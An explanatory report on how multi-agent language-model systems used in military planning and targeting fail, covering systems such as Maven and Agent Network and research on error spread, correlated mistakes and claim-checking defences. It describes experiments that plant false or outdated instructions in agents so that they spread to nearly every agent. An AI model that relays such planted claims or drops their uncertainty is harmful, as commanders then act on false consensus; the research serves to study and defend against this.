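# Failure modes of multi-agent language-model systems in military command and control

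## What is command and control, and where do language-model agents enter it?

Command and control (C2) is the authority and means a military commander uses to direct forces. Armed forces have used computers for this for decades. In the 2020s they also began using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to sort intelligence, draft plans, prepare target options and manage supply. Some of the newest designs are multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. Such a system can fail in ways that a single model cannot, because one agent's mistake can enter the work of the rest, or several agents can make the same mistake together. Most of what researchers know about these failures comes from civilian tasks and simulations, so how far it applies to a real headquarters has to be judged case by case.

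### The commander and the staff

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines command and control (C2) as the authority that a properly designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) gives nearly the same definition. The Air Force uses "C2 system" for the people, facilities, equipment, communications and procedures that serve the commander. Under these definitions, authority belongs to a person, so a language model can enter only as part of the C2 system, however capable it is. Most military uses so far are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a human formally decides.

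Much of what these models now do was once the work of a commander's staff, the officers and specialists who gather information and turn the commander's guidance into plans and orders. In American joint headquarters, the J2 section handles intelligence, J3 operations, J4 logistics and J5 plans. The guidance includes the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired outcome. Subordinates rely on the intent when their orders no longer fit events, and under the doctrine of mission command they also decide for themselves how to achieve it.

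The best-known description of military decision-making comes from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel, who divided it into a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). Observing means collecting reports, and orienting means making sense of them using what one already knows. The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. In the Air Force's current version, the commander understands, visualizes, decides and directs, but the purpose is still to make decisions quickly enough to gain an advantage. Much of the appeal of language models is their speed. A staff can take many hours to read a day's reports and draft options, while software can produce a draft in minutes. Most systems now in use or on trial help with observing, orienting and preparing options for the decision.

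A course of action is a candidate plan that a staff puts before its commander. AIAI, an artificial intelligence institute in Edinburgh, cites a 1994 U.S. defence dictionary for its definition of the term. By that definition, a recommended course of action includes a concept of the operation, the supporting organizations' judgement on whether they can sustain it, and a timed schedule of forces and supplies. In the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, tests each against the enemy's likely responses, and compares them before the commander chooses one.

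Targeting has its own cycle, which a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides into six phases. The commander sets the objectives. The staff then finds, studies and ranks targets whose loss would serve those objectives. Next it works out which weapons or other means could have the desired effect. The commander decides and assigns forces, the assigned units plan and carry out the mission, and the staff assesses the result to inform the next round.

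### From a language model to a network of agents

A language model by itself takes in text, such as a question about which bridges cross a river, produces text in response, and stops. An agent is a language model with a goal, tools and memory that takes several steps on its own. The program around the model supplies the goal and a list of tools, such as a search of an intelligence database or a route calculator. The model either answers or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

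Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, list five functions that characterize agents: planning, reflection, tool use, collaboration and memory. Reflection means assessing progress and changing the plan when conditions change. Rickli and Knappe also point out that humans still set the broad goals, so using an agent is a form of delegation. In a headquarters, a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent may take ten further steps from a wrong answer before anyone reads it.

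When several agents share one job, something has to divide the work, often another agent called the coordinator. The coordinator splits the job into parts, sends each part to a suitable agent, and combines the results into one product. A system can also work without a coordinator. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents receive messages from which others, and it has three basic forms.

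In a chain, each agent works on the output of the one before it, so the last agent may never see the original report. In a star, the specialist agents exchange messages only with the coordinator, so each learns about the others' work only through what the coordinator passes on. In a mesh, every agent can message every other. Six agents need five links in a chain or a star but fifteen in a mesh, since n agents can form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Real systems often mix these forms, for instance by using a short chain of agents in place of one specialist in a star.

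### Systems in use and on trial

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the most widely used of the American systems. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put its users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every combatant command, the top-level American headquarters for a region or a global function, already had it. NATO allies use it too.

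The fullest public account of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven puts many data feeds on one map; U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery. A user can select a possible target and compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen, and none of these functions requires a language model.

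Language models were added to Maven later, letting users question documents in ordinary language and set up assistants with access to their organization's data. The evidence for this layer is thinner. CSIS relied on unpublished Palantir documents, interviews in a recent book, and company demonstrations, one of which showed features that were still only planned. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* relays a *Washington Post* report that Maven and Anthropic's model Claude together suggested hundreds of targets in the 2026 war with Iran. The tools in the CSIS account are mostly assistants that serve individual users rather than agents that hand work to one another, so findings about multi-agent systems apply to Maven only to the extent that its users connect those assistants.

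CSIS reports that Anthropic alone had powered Maven's language-model functions up to the spring of 2026, when a dispute over permitted uses led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS says it is unclear which, if any, Maven will use. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has promised that the department will never again depend on a single model.

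The Pentagon also wants Maven to help connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services and with allies. Cameron Stanley, the official in charge, credited Maven with helping to hit 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. Harper reports that in the same appearance Stanley admitted the department was not good at integrating its supply chains. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technical experts built dozens of prototype apps during that war alongside the staff who run military transport, but prototypes fall well short of a working supply system. An Army intelligence adviser similarly said in Mitchell (2026), *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, that automated target recognition had proved useful but automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today".

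Outsiders have lately found it harder to learn who is responsible for the system. In November, Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Stanley's office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, after a presidential order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but the new name does not reflect a change in the technology.

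Thunderforge is a planning system intended from the start to use several agents. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the design also included Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. The contract announcement, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, describes agents that simulate wargames and refine courses of action. Defense One (2025) reported that the system was intended for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which would use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and carry out strategic assessments.

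Those are aims, and evidence on performance is poor. *Media Monitor* (2026), a short news summary, reports that both commands have the technology and that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization". The same figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the company's eBook, but there it covers all strategic and operational planning time, and mission analysis is only one early step of planning. Until someone publishes the tasks, the number of teams and how the testers judged quality, the 36% is best read as a vendor's claim.

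COA-GPT, an experimental U.S. Army Research Laboratory platform for generating and comparing courses of action, is further from use. Soldiers tried it at a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders at several levels can direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to its announcement, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory published no results from the exercise with that announcement, but its programme manager, Amar Marathe, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle.

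The Pentagon's Agent Network comes closest to a multi-agent system for C2. The Pentagon launched it on 25 June 2026 with Pacific, Southern and European Commands, and hired Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller firm that specialises in AI orchestration software. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Perez, writing for MeriTalk, adds that the work starts with decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that the long-term goal is one common network to replace each unit's separate tools.

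The Pentagon also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Pentagon owns the system and made these claims at launch, when it promised testing but gave no test results. Even if commanders make every formal choice, the agents that scan the feeds and write up the options still have considerable influence, because they help determine which developments a commander hears about. A defence intelligence official outside the programme raised a different worry in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Offices across the department are starting to deploy agents and let staff build their own, and the official said that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

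Army Cyber Command has gone furthest in giving agents the jobs of a human team, though its teams work on computer networks and do not plan battles. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, describes Task Force Lexington, which the command set up in April 2026 with about a dozen people. The task force began with a few agent roles, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and has now mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents start in a sandbox, an isolated test network, and move onto the Army's network over time. Humans check their work there and retrain them before the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that so far none had strayed, and that the command plans to reduce the guardrails step by step as the agents learn. His statement is the only public evidence of how the agents have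 performed.

The same command also has plans to use agents for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would navigate an adversary's computer systems on their own and "neutralize" targets there. The programme is at an early stage, and the documents were sent to potential contractors, so they describe what the Army would like to buy.

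### An invented staff

Public descriptions of these systems leave out almost everything about how messages pass between agents. To make the failures easier to follow, this report uses a fixed example, an invented staff of six agents that serves one human commander. The example does not describe any fielded system.

- The fusion agent combines drone imagery, intercepted radio traffic and written reports into a single account of where the enemy is.
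- The target agent turns that account into candidate targets, with a location and a reason for each.
- The review agent checks each candidate against the law of armed conflict and estimates the harm to civilians.
- The force agent proposes which aircraft or guns should carry out the mission.
- The supply agent tracks fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and reports whether a plan is sustainable.
- The coordinator divides the work, collects the results and writes the page of options that goes to the commander.

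Suppose the commander's intent is to keep enemy artillery from shelling a road until the civilians on it have left. A drone photographs long vehicles in a walled yard, and a radio intercept from the same district mentions rockets. The fusion agent reports probable rocket launchers in the yard. The target agent writes an entry for it, and the review agent looks for protected sites and people nearby. The force agent proposes two aircraft, and the supply agent confirms the right bombs are in stock. The coordinator puts this plan on one page with two alternatives, and the commander approves one or sends the page back.

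Unless a later example changes it, the agents form a star topology, in which the five specialists exchange messages only with the coordinator. The other agents work from the fusion agent's sentence about launchers, without the photograph or the intercept. The commander reads the finished page and would have to ask for the messages used to produce it.

Six kinds of failure can follow:

- Spread, or error propagation: a wrong statement in one agent's output passes into the work of others. It can end in false consensus, where most agents rely on the statement and keep doing so.
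- Shared error, or correlated failure: several agents go wrong together more often than independent chance would produce.
- Missing checks: no agent verifies a claim, though the design assumed that one of them would.
- Lost intent: the agents complete their tasks after those tasks have stopped serving the commander's purpose.
- Weak human review: the commander approves an option despite contrary evidence, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias, or has no time to look for any.
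- Escalation: the agents recommend steps that make a conflict more intense or wider in scope.

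## How does one wrong statement spread through a network of agents?

An agent that receives a wrong statement from another agent often cannot see the evidence behind it, so it accepts the statement as fact and restates it in its own words. Each restatement can drop the source, the date and any expression of doubt. The statement then appears in several documents, and an agent that receives them all may treat the repetition as confirmation, even though every copy comes from the same mistake.

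### A misdated photograph

Suppose the invented staff's drone photographed the walled yard on Monday, the rocket launchers drove away on Tuesday, and a radio outage delayed the image file until Thursday. The fusion agent mistakes the file's arrival date for the date of the photograph. A radio intercept from the same district on Thursday mentions rockets, so the two reports seem to match, and the fusion agent writes that launchers are probably in the yard as of Thursday.

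The coordinator sends that sentence to the target agent. The target agent's form has fields for type, location and time but none for uncertainty, so the agent drops the word "probably". The review agent estimates how many civilians live near "the launcher site". The force agent proposes two aircraft to hit the launchers, and the supply agent confirms that the bombs for the launcher mission are in stock. All five specialists have now mentioned launchers in the yard, so the coordinator writes that intelligence, targeting and legal review agree. The commander sees five agents in agreement, though they all depend on the same old photograph.

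The target, review, force and supply agents each did their own task correctly. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a factuality error, which contradicts the facts, from a faithfulness error, which contradicts or goes beyond the evidence the agent had. The fusion agent made both errors, because the photograph carried Monday's date. The target agent's entry was false but faithful to its input. A checker that compares each agent's output only with that agent's input could therefore catch the fusion agent's mistake but not the target agent's false entry.

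*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that uncertainty is lost at the handoff. An agent may have several plausible readings of the evidence, but the next step accepts only one answer, query or completed field. The next agent then builds on that output while the uncertainty is still unresolved.

A confidence figure helps only if it stays attached to the right claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a value can be passed between agents after losing its connection to what it qualified. If the fusion agent was 70% sure that the long vehicles were launchers, a later agent might take 70% as the chance that launchers are in the yard today. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that meaning can also shift with no obvious error at any single step, because agents exchange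 ordinary sentences rather than messages with a guaranteed format.

### The arithmetic of handoffs

Small error rates add up over several handoffs. Suppose the six agents work in a chain that ends with the commander, with six handoffs in total. If each handoff independently adds an error 3% of the time and no later agent removes it, the chance that no handoff adds an error is 0.97⁶, or about 83%. About 17% of the finished products therefore contain at least one error. If a check at each handoff catches half of the new errors, the rate per handoff falls to 1.5% and the share of products with an error falls to about 9%.

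The star topology needs more handoffs for the same job because every message goes through the coordinator. If the coordinator rewrites each message it relays, the number of handoffs rises from six to ten, and the share of flawed products rises to about 26%.

The 3% is an illustration, since nobody has published a measured rate for a military system. The independence assumption may overstate how well the checks work, because a checker built on the same model as the writer may miss the same errors. The calculation may also overstate how far errors spread, because it doesn't account for later agents correcting them.

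### A model of adoption

Xie and colleagues study the spread of a false statement much as epidemiologists study the spread of an infection. An agent has "adopted" the statement if its output asserts the statement or its conclusion depends on it. By the second test, the supply agent has adopted the statement about the launchers even if it reports only a number of bombs.

Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the statement by round t. The update rule is:

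sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages reach agent i. Beta (β) is the transmission rate, the probability that one message from an adopter leads the receiver to use the statement as a premise. Delta (δ) is the recovery rate, the probability that an adopter drops the statement in a given round through self-correction, outside verification or forgetting. The first term covers agents that keep the statement, and the second those that newly adopt it.

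The term in square brackets represents repetition. When β is 0.37, a message from one adopter converts the receiver 37% of the time, and messages from three adopters convert it 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³ = 0.75). The model treats the three messages as independent chances to persuade, even if they all describe the same photograph.

Coverage is the average of sᵢ over all agents, or the share of the network that relies on the statement. Xie and colleagues define false consensus as coverage that stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds, so a brief spike that the agents then correct does not count.

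While few agents have adopted the statement, the rule is nearly linear, and each round approximately multiplies the vector of probabilities by (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the identity matrix and A is a table of ones and zeros recording who receives whose messages. Long-run growth depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. The error grows if (1 − δ) + βρ(A) > 1, which simplifies to βρ(A) > δ.

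In a mesh of n agents the spectral radius is n − 1, so a six-agent mesh has a radius of 5. For a mesh, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 for transmission and δ = 0.025 for recovery. With these values, β times the radius is 1.85, or 74 times δ, and the number of adopters would at first nearly triple each round. Better recovery alone could not stop this, because δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Even if half the adopters dropped the statement every round, β would have to fall below 0.10 to stop the spread.

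The condition never predicts growth in a strictly one-way chain, where messages only move forward. Such a chain has no loop for an error to circulate in, so every eigenvalue of A is zero, and βρ(A) is zero however high β is. An error can still reach the last agent, which writes the commander's page. With β at 0.92, an error in the first of six agents would survive all five links about 66% of the time in a single pass.

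Xie and colleagues wired their chain this way. Their calibration used five agents, five rounds and 20 trials per topology. The table gives their fitted values and the spectral radius calculated from the wiring.

| Topology | β | δ | Spectral radius | β × radius | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on the links drawn | – | 82% |
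| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

The one-way chain did not meet the growth condition, but the wrong statement still reached 92% coverage. A designer who used that condition as a safety test would have approved the chain.

The researchers obtained the fitted values by tracking a meaningless random codeword and counting an agent as an adopter once its output contained that codeword. The values therefore measure how readily agents copy a tag, which may differ a lot from how readily they accept a false report about launchers. The close fit is also weak support for the model, since each fit adjusted two parameters to match four points on a curve. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic for early analysis and do not offer it as a calibrated prediction of risk. A headquarters can use the model to see which quantities matter, but should not put its numbers in a safety case.

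### Six frameworks with an outdated notice

A second experiment in *From Spark to Fire* is more like the case of the misdated photograph. The researchers planted a notice in the first agent's standing instructions saying that a data source had changed. The notice was plausible but outdated. They then ran teams built with six widely available multi-agent frameworks: LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. Each team had three or four agents, most of them in software roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer.

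In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did, with wide variation between runs. The error moved down chain networks one step at a time, spread to all workers in star networks once the central agent had adopted it, and reached every agent in mesh networks within three steps. It also spread through teams that had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. When the error began with a worker in a star network instead of the central agent, the infection rate was only 10–16%.

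The notice's place in the first agent's standing instructions probably explains some of this. Developers train language models to follow those instructions, so the agent had more reason to accept the notice than a colleague's remark. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely reached the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did in 47% of runs. An ordinary mistake in a message may therefore be much less likely to spread than the first result suggests. A mistake in a database that every agent is instructed to trust is more like the planted notice.

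The study also argues that errors become harder to reverse with time, an effect it calls consensus inertia. Correction at step two came after 1.0 "polluted" rounds on average, and correction at step six after 3.9. But this measure counts the wrong material produced before the correction, so it necessarily rises with delay. It shows how much work someone would have to redo but doesn't test whether the agents resist a late correction.

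### Tracing each claim to its origin

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that checks messages without changing the network's topology. A program between the agents splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record, blocks those that contradict it, and treats the rest as uncertain. Depending on the setting, it forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag, verifies only those from influential agents such as coordinators, or verifies them all.

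When the program blocks a claim, it returns the message to the sender for a rewrite, along with the conflicting evidence. After a set number of failed attempts, it drops claims it has identified as false and forwards unresolved ones with a high-risk tag. The record also stores each claim's source and the claims that depend on it, so an investigator can trace a wrong conclusion back to the agent that introduced it.

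The researchers tested the defence on one framework per topology, using planted false messages. Without the defence, the error stayed out of the final product in about 2% of runs. With it, the error stayed out in 89% of runs on the fastest setting and 94% on the strictest. When each agent instead reviewed its own message before sending it, the figure was 32%.

Detection did almost nothing without the power to block or return a message. When the researchers removed that power but left detection running, the success rate fell to 3%, barely better than with no defence.

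In the fitted model, the defence worked by reducing transmission. In LangGraph, under the fastest setting, the transmission rate β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. Fitted recovery was zero in the defended runs, so the growth condition still predicted slow growth in all of them. The runs may have ended before the error got far, and it would have more time to spread in a staff that works for days.

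The defence also slows the system down. Producing a safe result took about 150 seconds in the fastest setting and 218 in the strictest, compared with about 41 seconds for an undefended run. The Pentagon has promised commanders options "within seconds", and a defence that takes minutes would remove some of that advantage.

The record of confirmed claims is a larger problem for military use. The researchers built a knowledge base for questions with settled answers, but nobody can build one for the current position of an enemy's launchers. Suppose Monday's sighting of launchers in a yard was correct and entered the record as confirmed. If the launchers then left, a report on Thursday that the yard is empty would contradict the record, and the program could block the report even though it is true. The record stores timestamps, but a military version would also need rules for when a confirmed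 claim expires.

### Measuring how far an error travels

The growth condition uses one transmission value for a whole network. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each agent separately, with a method called REPA. The method runs the same question through the system twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another language model then scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs.

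From these pairs, REPA estimates how changes in earlier messages combine to change each agent's input, and how that change in input affects the agent's output. It multiplies these effects along each path through the network and adds the results. If one agent passes on half of a disturbance and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, 40% of the original disturbance gets through both. The sum stops at the longest path, so the method also works for a one-way chain.

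Yu and colleagues tested whether REPA could predict which combinations of workflow and error would disturb the final answer most. They used three Qwen models and six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A simpler method, which related the inserted error directly to the final answer and ignored the agents in between, reached only 0.47, so knowing how individual agents respond helped to rank the weak points.

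REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the damage. On scores from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. The measurements were also not fully blind, because the scoring model received a description of the inserted error, though it was told not to treat this as evidence. A staff could reasonably use such a method to choose where to add a check, but not to estimate how often its plans will be wrong.

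REPA did help with repairs. Accuracy fell to 17% when the researchers deliberately disabled agents, and restoring only the agent REPA picked brought it back to 31%, against 32% with every agent working. In another test, giving retrieved documents to a single agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no documents, while the system processed 16% more text. The questions in that test contained no inserted error, so the gain shows that well-placed documents help, but it is weak evidence that they would stop a false statement already in circulation.

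In the paired runs, an error inserted at one agent lowered accuracy by only about 2–4 points on average, while the same kind of error in the input shared by all agents lowered it by 16–27 points. When the error was at one agent, the others still had a clean copy of the shared material. In the invented staff, the fusion agent's sentence is the shared material for everyone else, so a mistake in it would probably have an effect closer to the larger drop. Giving the target and review agents access to the photograph would bring the effect closer to the smaller drop.

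### When later agents reduce the error

Errors do not always grow as they move through a network. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten encyclopaedic topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for how poorly the evidence supported it.

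In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The researchers also followed problem claims from one agent to the next. The receiving agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, preserved 21% and made 7% worse. Most of the rest disappeared from the text. If each agent in the earlier chain also repaired a third of the existing errors, about 8% of products would be flawed after six handoffs instead of 17%.

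Despite this improvement, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later agents deleted or "corrected" claims that had been right. A single agent with retrieved documents scored 0.815, higher than the chain. For a commander, a lost warning can matter as much as an invented target, and a chain that cuts details to make reports cleaner could remove the date on a photograph.

The design also makes the main result hard to interpret. The published averages imply that the main runs always put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The average for GPT-5.3 matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA's matches the score for third agents. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a change of model rather than the benefit of another reader. In a separate comparison of six orders, the final score ranged from 0.263 to 0.338 and was lowest with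 LLaMA last. The paper also mentions planted errors and chains of five and seven agents in its setup but gives no results for them.

The difference from *From Spark to Fire* is probably due to what later agents can know. A language model has seen many accounts of photosynthesis in training and can recognize a wrong one, but it cannot learn from training whether launchers were in a particular yard on Thursday. Military agents would have similar background knowledge about a weapon's range or the rules for protecting hospitals, so errors about those subjects might well shrink along a chain, while errors about the current situation would not unless a later agent had access to the original evidence.

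### Catalogues of failure

Experiments with planted errors show what happens after a mistake, but not how often real systems make one. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known taxonomy of failures from actual runs. The researchers studied seven frameworks on coding, mathematics and general tasks and sorted the failures into 14 modes, based on more than 1,600 run records. The modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result.

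Several failure modes correspond to steps in the photograph's path. An agent can lose part of the conversation history, fail to ask for clarification, or ignore what another agent told it. In the summary by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the underlying model. That would suggest that a better model alone leaves much of the problem in place, although the models in the collection are now old. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also object that MAST can't be used to predict which failures a particular design is likely to have.

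Later work has found gaps in MAST's coverage. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with 65 types of failure drawn from research papers and GitHub. About two-thirds of the recorded failures had no counterpart in MAST, though MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from systems in which all agents shared a workspace and a coordinator. Agents that have different owners and keep private data fail in additional ways, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need. Allied headquarters, or two commands with separate classified networks, would be more like this second kind of system.

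The nearest high-stakes comparison comes from medicine. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found ten recurrent failures in how teams of medical agents understand a case, discuss it and combine their opinions. Two clinicians independently labelled 360 interaction logs, with an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Experts can thus identify these failures fairly consistently when they have the full logs, but the commander in the invented staff sees only the final page.

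### What military work would add

None of these experiments used military data. Their tasks were mostly software, mathematics, encyclopaedic questions and medical cases, with right answers that the researchers knew and that did not change during the run. Three features of military operations would change how a wrong statement spreads, and the experiments give only indirect evidence about each.

Military information can become outdated as it spreads. If launchers were seen in a yard on Monday and have since moved, a search for invented or unsupported statements would not flag the report, because it rests on a real observation. The closest test is the outdated notice in *From Spark to Fire*, which the agents mostly accepted. To catch outdated reports, every claim would need separate timestamps for the observation and the message, and every agent would have to pass both on unchanged.

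Most experiments with planted errors put one false statement in one place, which leaves other evidence to contradict it. An enemy who parks decoys in the yard and orders false radio traffic creates several original sources that agree. Tracing the claim to its origin would turn up a recent photograph and a genuine intercept that both support the wrong conclusion. Xie and colleagues found that disguised false claims spread far more successfully than plain ones, so results from accidental errors probably understate the risk from deliberate deception.

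A broken communications link can keep an error from reaching the agents on the far side. But if the wrong message gets through and the correction does not, the agents that are cut off keep planning against the old target. When the link returns, delayed reports arrive in a batch with new arrival times, which is how the fusion agent misdated the photograph.

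## Why do separate agents make the same mistake?

Agents that never exchange a message can still fail together if they depend on the same thing. They may run on the same base model, or on different models trained on much of the same text. They may also share instructions, a data feed or a supplier. Engineers call this shared dependence a common cause. Cutting the links between agents stops an error from spreading by message, but doesn't stop each agent from making the same mistake independently.

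### Three readings of one photograph

Suppose that after the misdated photograph, the invented staff's commander stops relying on the fusion agent alone. Three agents now examine every new photograph without seeing one another's answers. A photograph taken on Friday shows three long trucks in the yard, and all three agents report them as rocket launchers. The trucks belong to a well-drilling company and carry their drilling masts folded flat.

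| What the agents share | How all three could go wrong | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model confuses folded masts with launch tubes, and so does every copy of it | A different model |
| Training data | Different models learned from the same pictures, few of which showed drilling trucks | Models trained on different data |
| Tuning | Developers rewarded each model for firm answers, so none reports its doubts | Models tuned in different ways |
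| Prompt | The instructions tell every agent to treat long vehicles in this district as launchers | Instructions that different people wrote |
| Data feed | Software cropped the company's sign out of the picture before any agent saw it | A second sensor or a human observer |
| Cloud or supplier | All three agents stop when the servers or the contract fail | A second supplier on separate servers |

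The loss of a supplier is at least visible to the staff. The other causes produce three matching reports, which look like confirmation.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose 30% of each checker's misses come from a cause that makes all three miss the same error. That cause alone lets 3% of errors through (0.3 × 10%). The remaining misses coincide by chance on only about 0.04% of errors, so all three miss about 3% in total, roughly 30 times the rate if their misses were independent.

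Extra checkers barely help, because the common cause defeats them too. Reducing the common share of misses from 30% to 10% would help much more, lowering the overall miss rate to about 1.1%. The calculation assumes that the common cause always defeats every checker and that all other misses are independent. In practice, a common cause may defeat only two of three checkers.

A second formula converts correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent votes:

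effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

A group of n agents is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent votes.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, their covariance of rσ² raises the variance of the average to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent agents whose average would have that variance. It approaches 1/r as n grows, so with a correlation of 0.5, any number of agents counts as at most two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*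 (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of language models that judge other models' work.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, notes that the formula assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that, when applied to raw errors, the formula is exact only if the agents' errors have equal variances. For answers that are simply right or wrong, that usually means equal error rates.

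The formula also describes an average, so it can mislead a designer who needs at least one checker to notice a problem. The three checkers with the 30% common cause have a correlation of about 0.28, so by the formula they are worth 1.9 independent votes. A group of 1.9 independent checkers, if it could exist, would miss about 1.2% of errors, but these three together miss 3%.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

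Software engineers met this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a voting routine picks the majority output. Early estimates of its reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

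Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, including two cases on which eight programs failed. Only about 126 such shared failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

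Some of the students made the same reasoning mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited precision. More than one overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Studying at different universities did little to prevent shared mistakes, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared at both.

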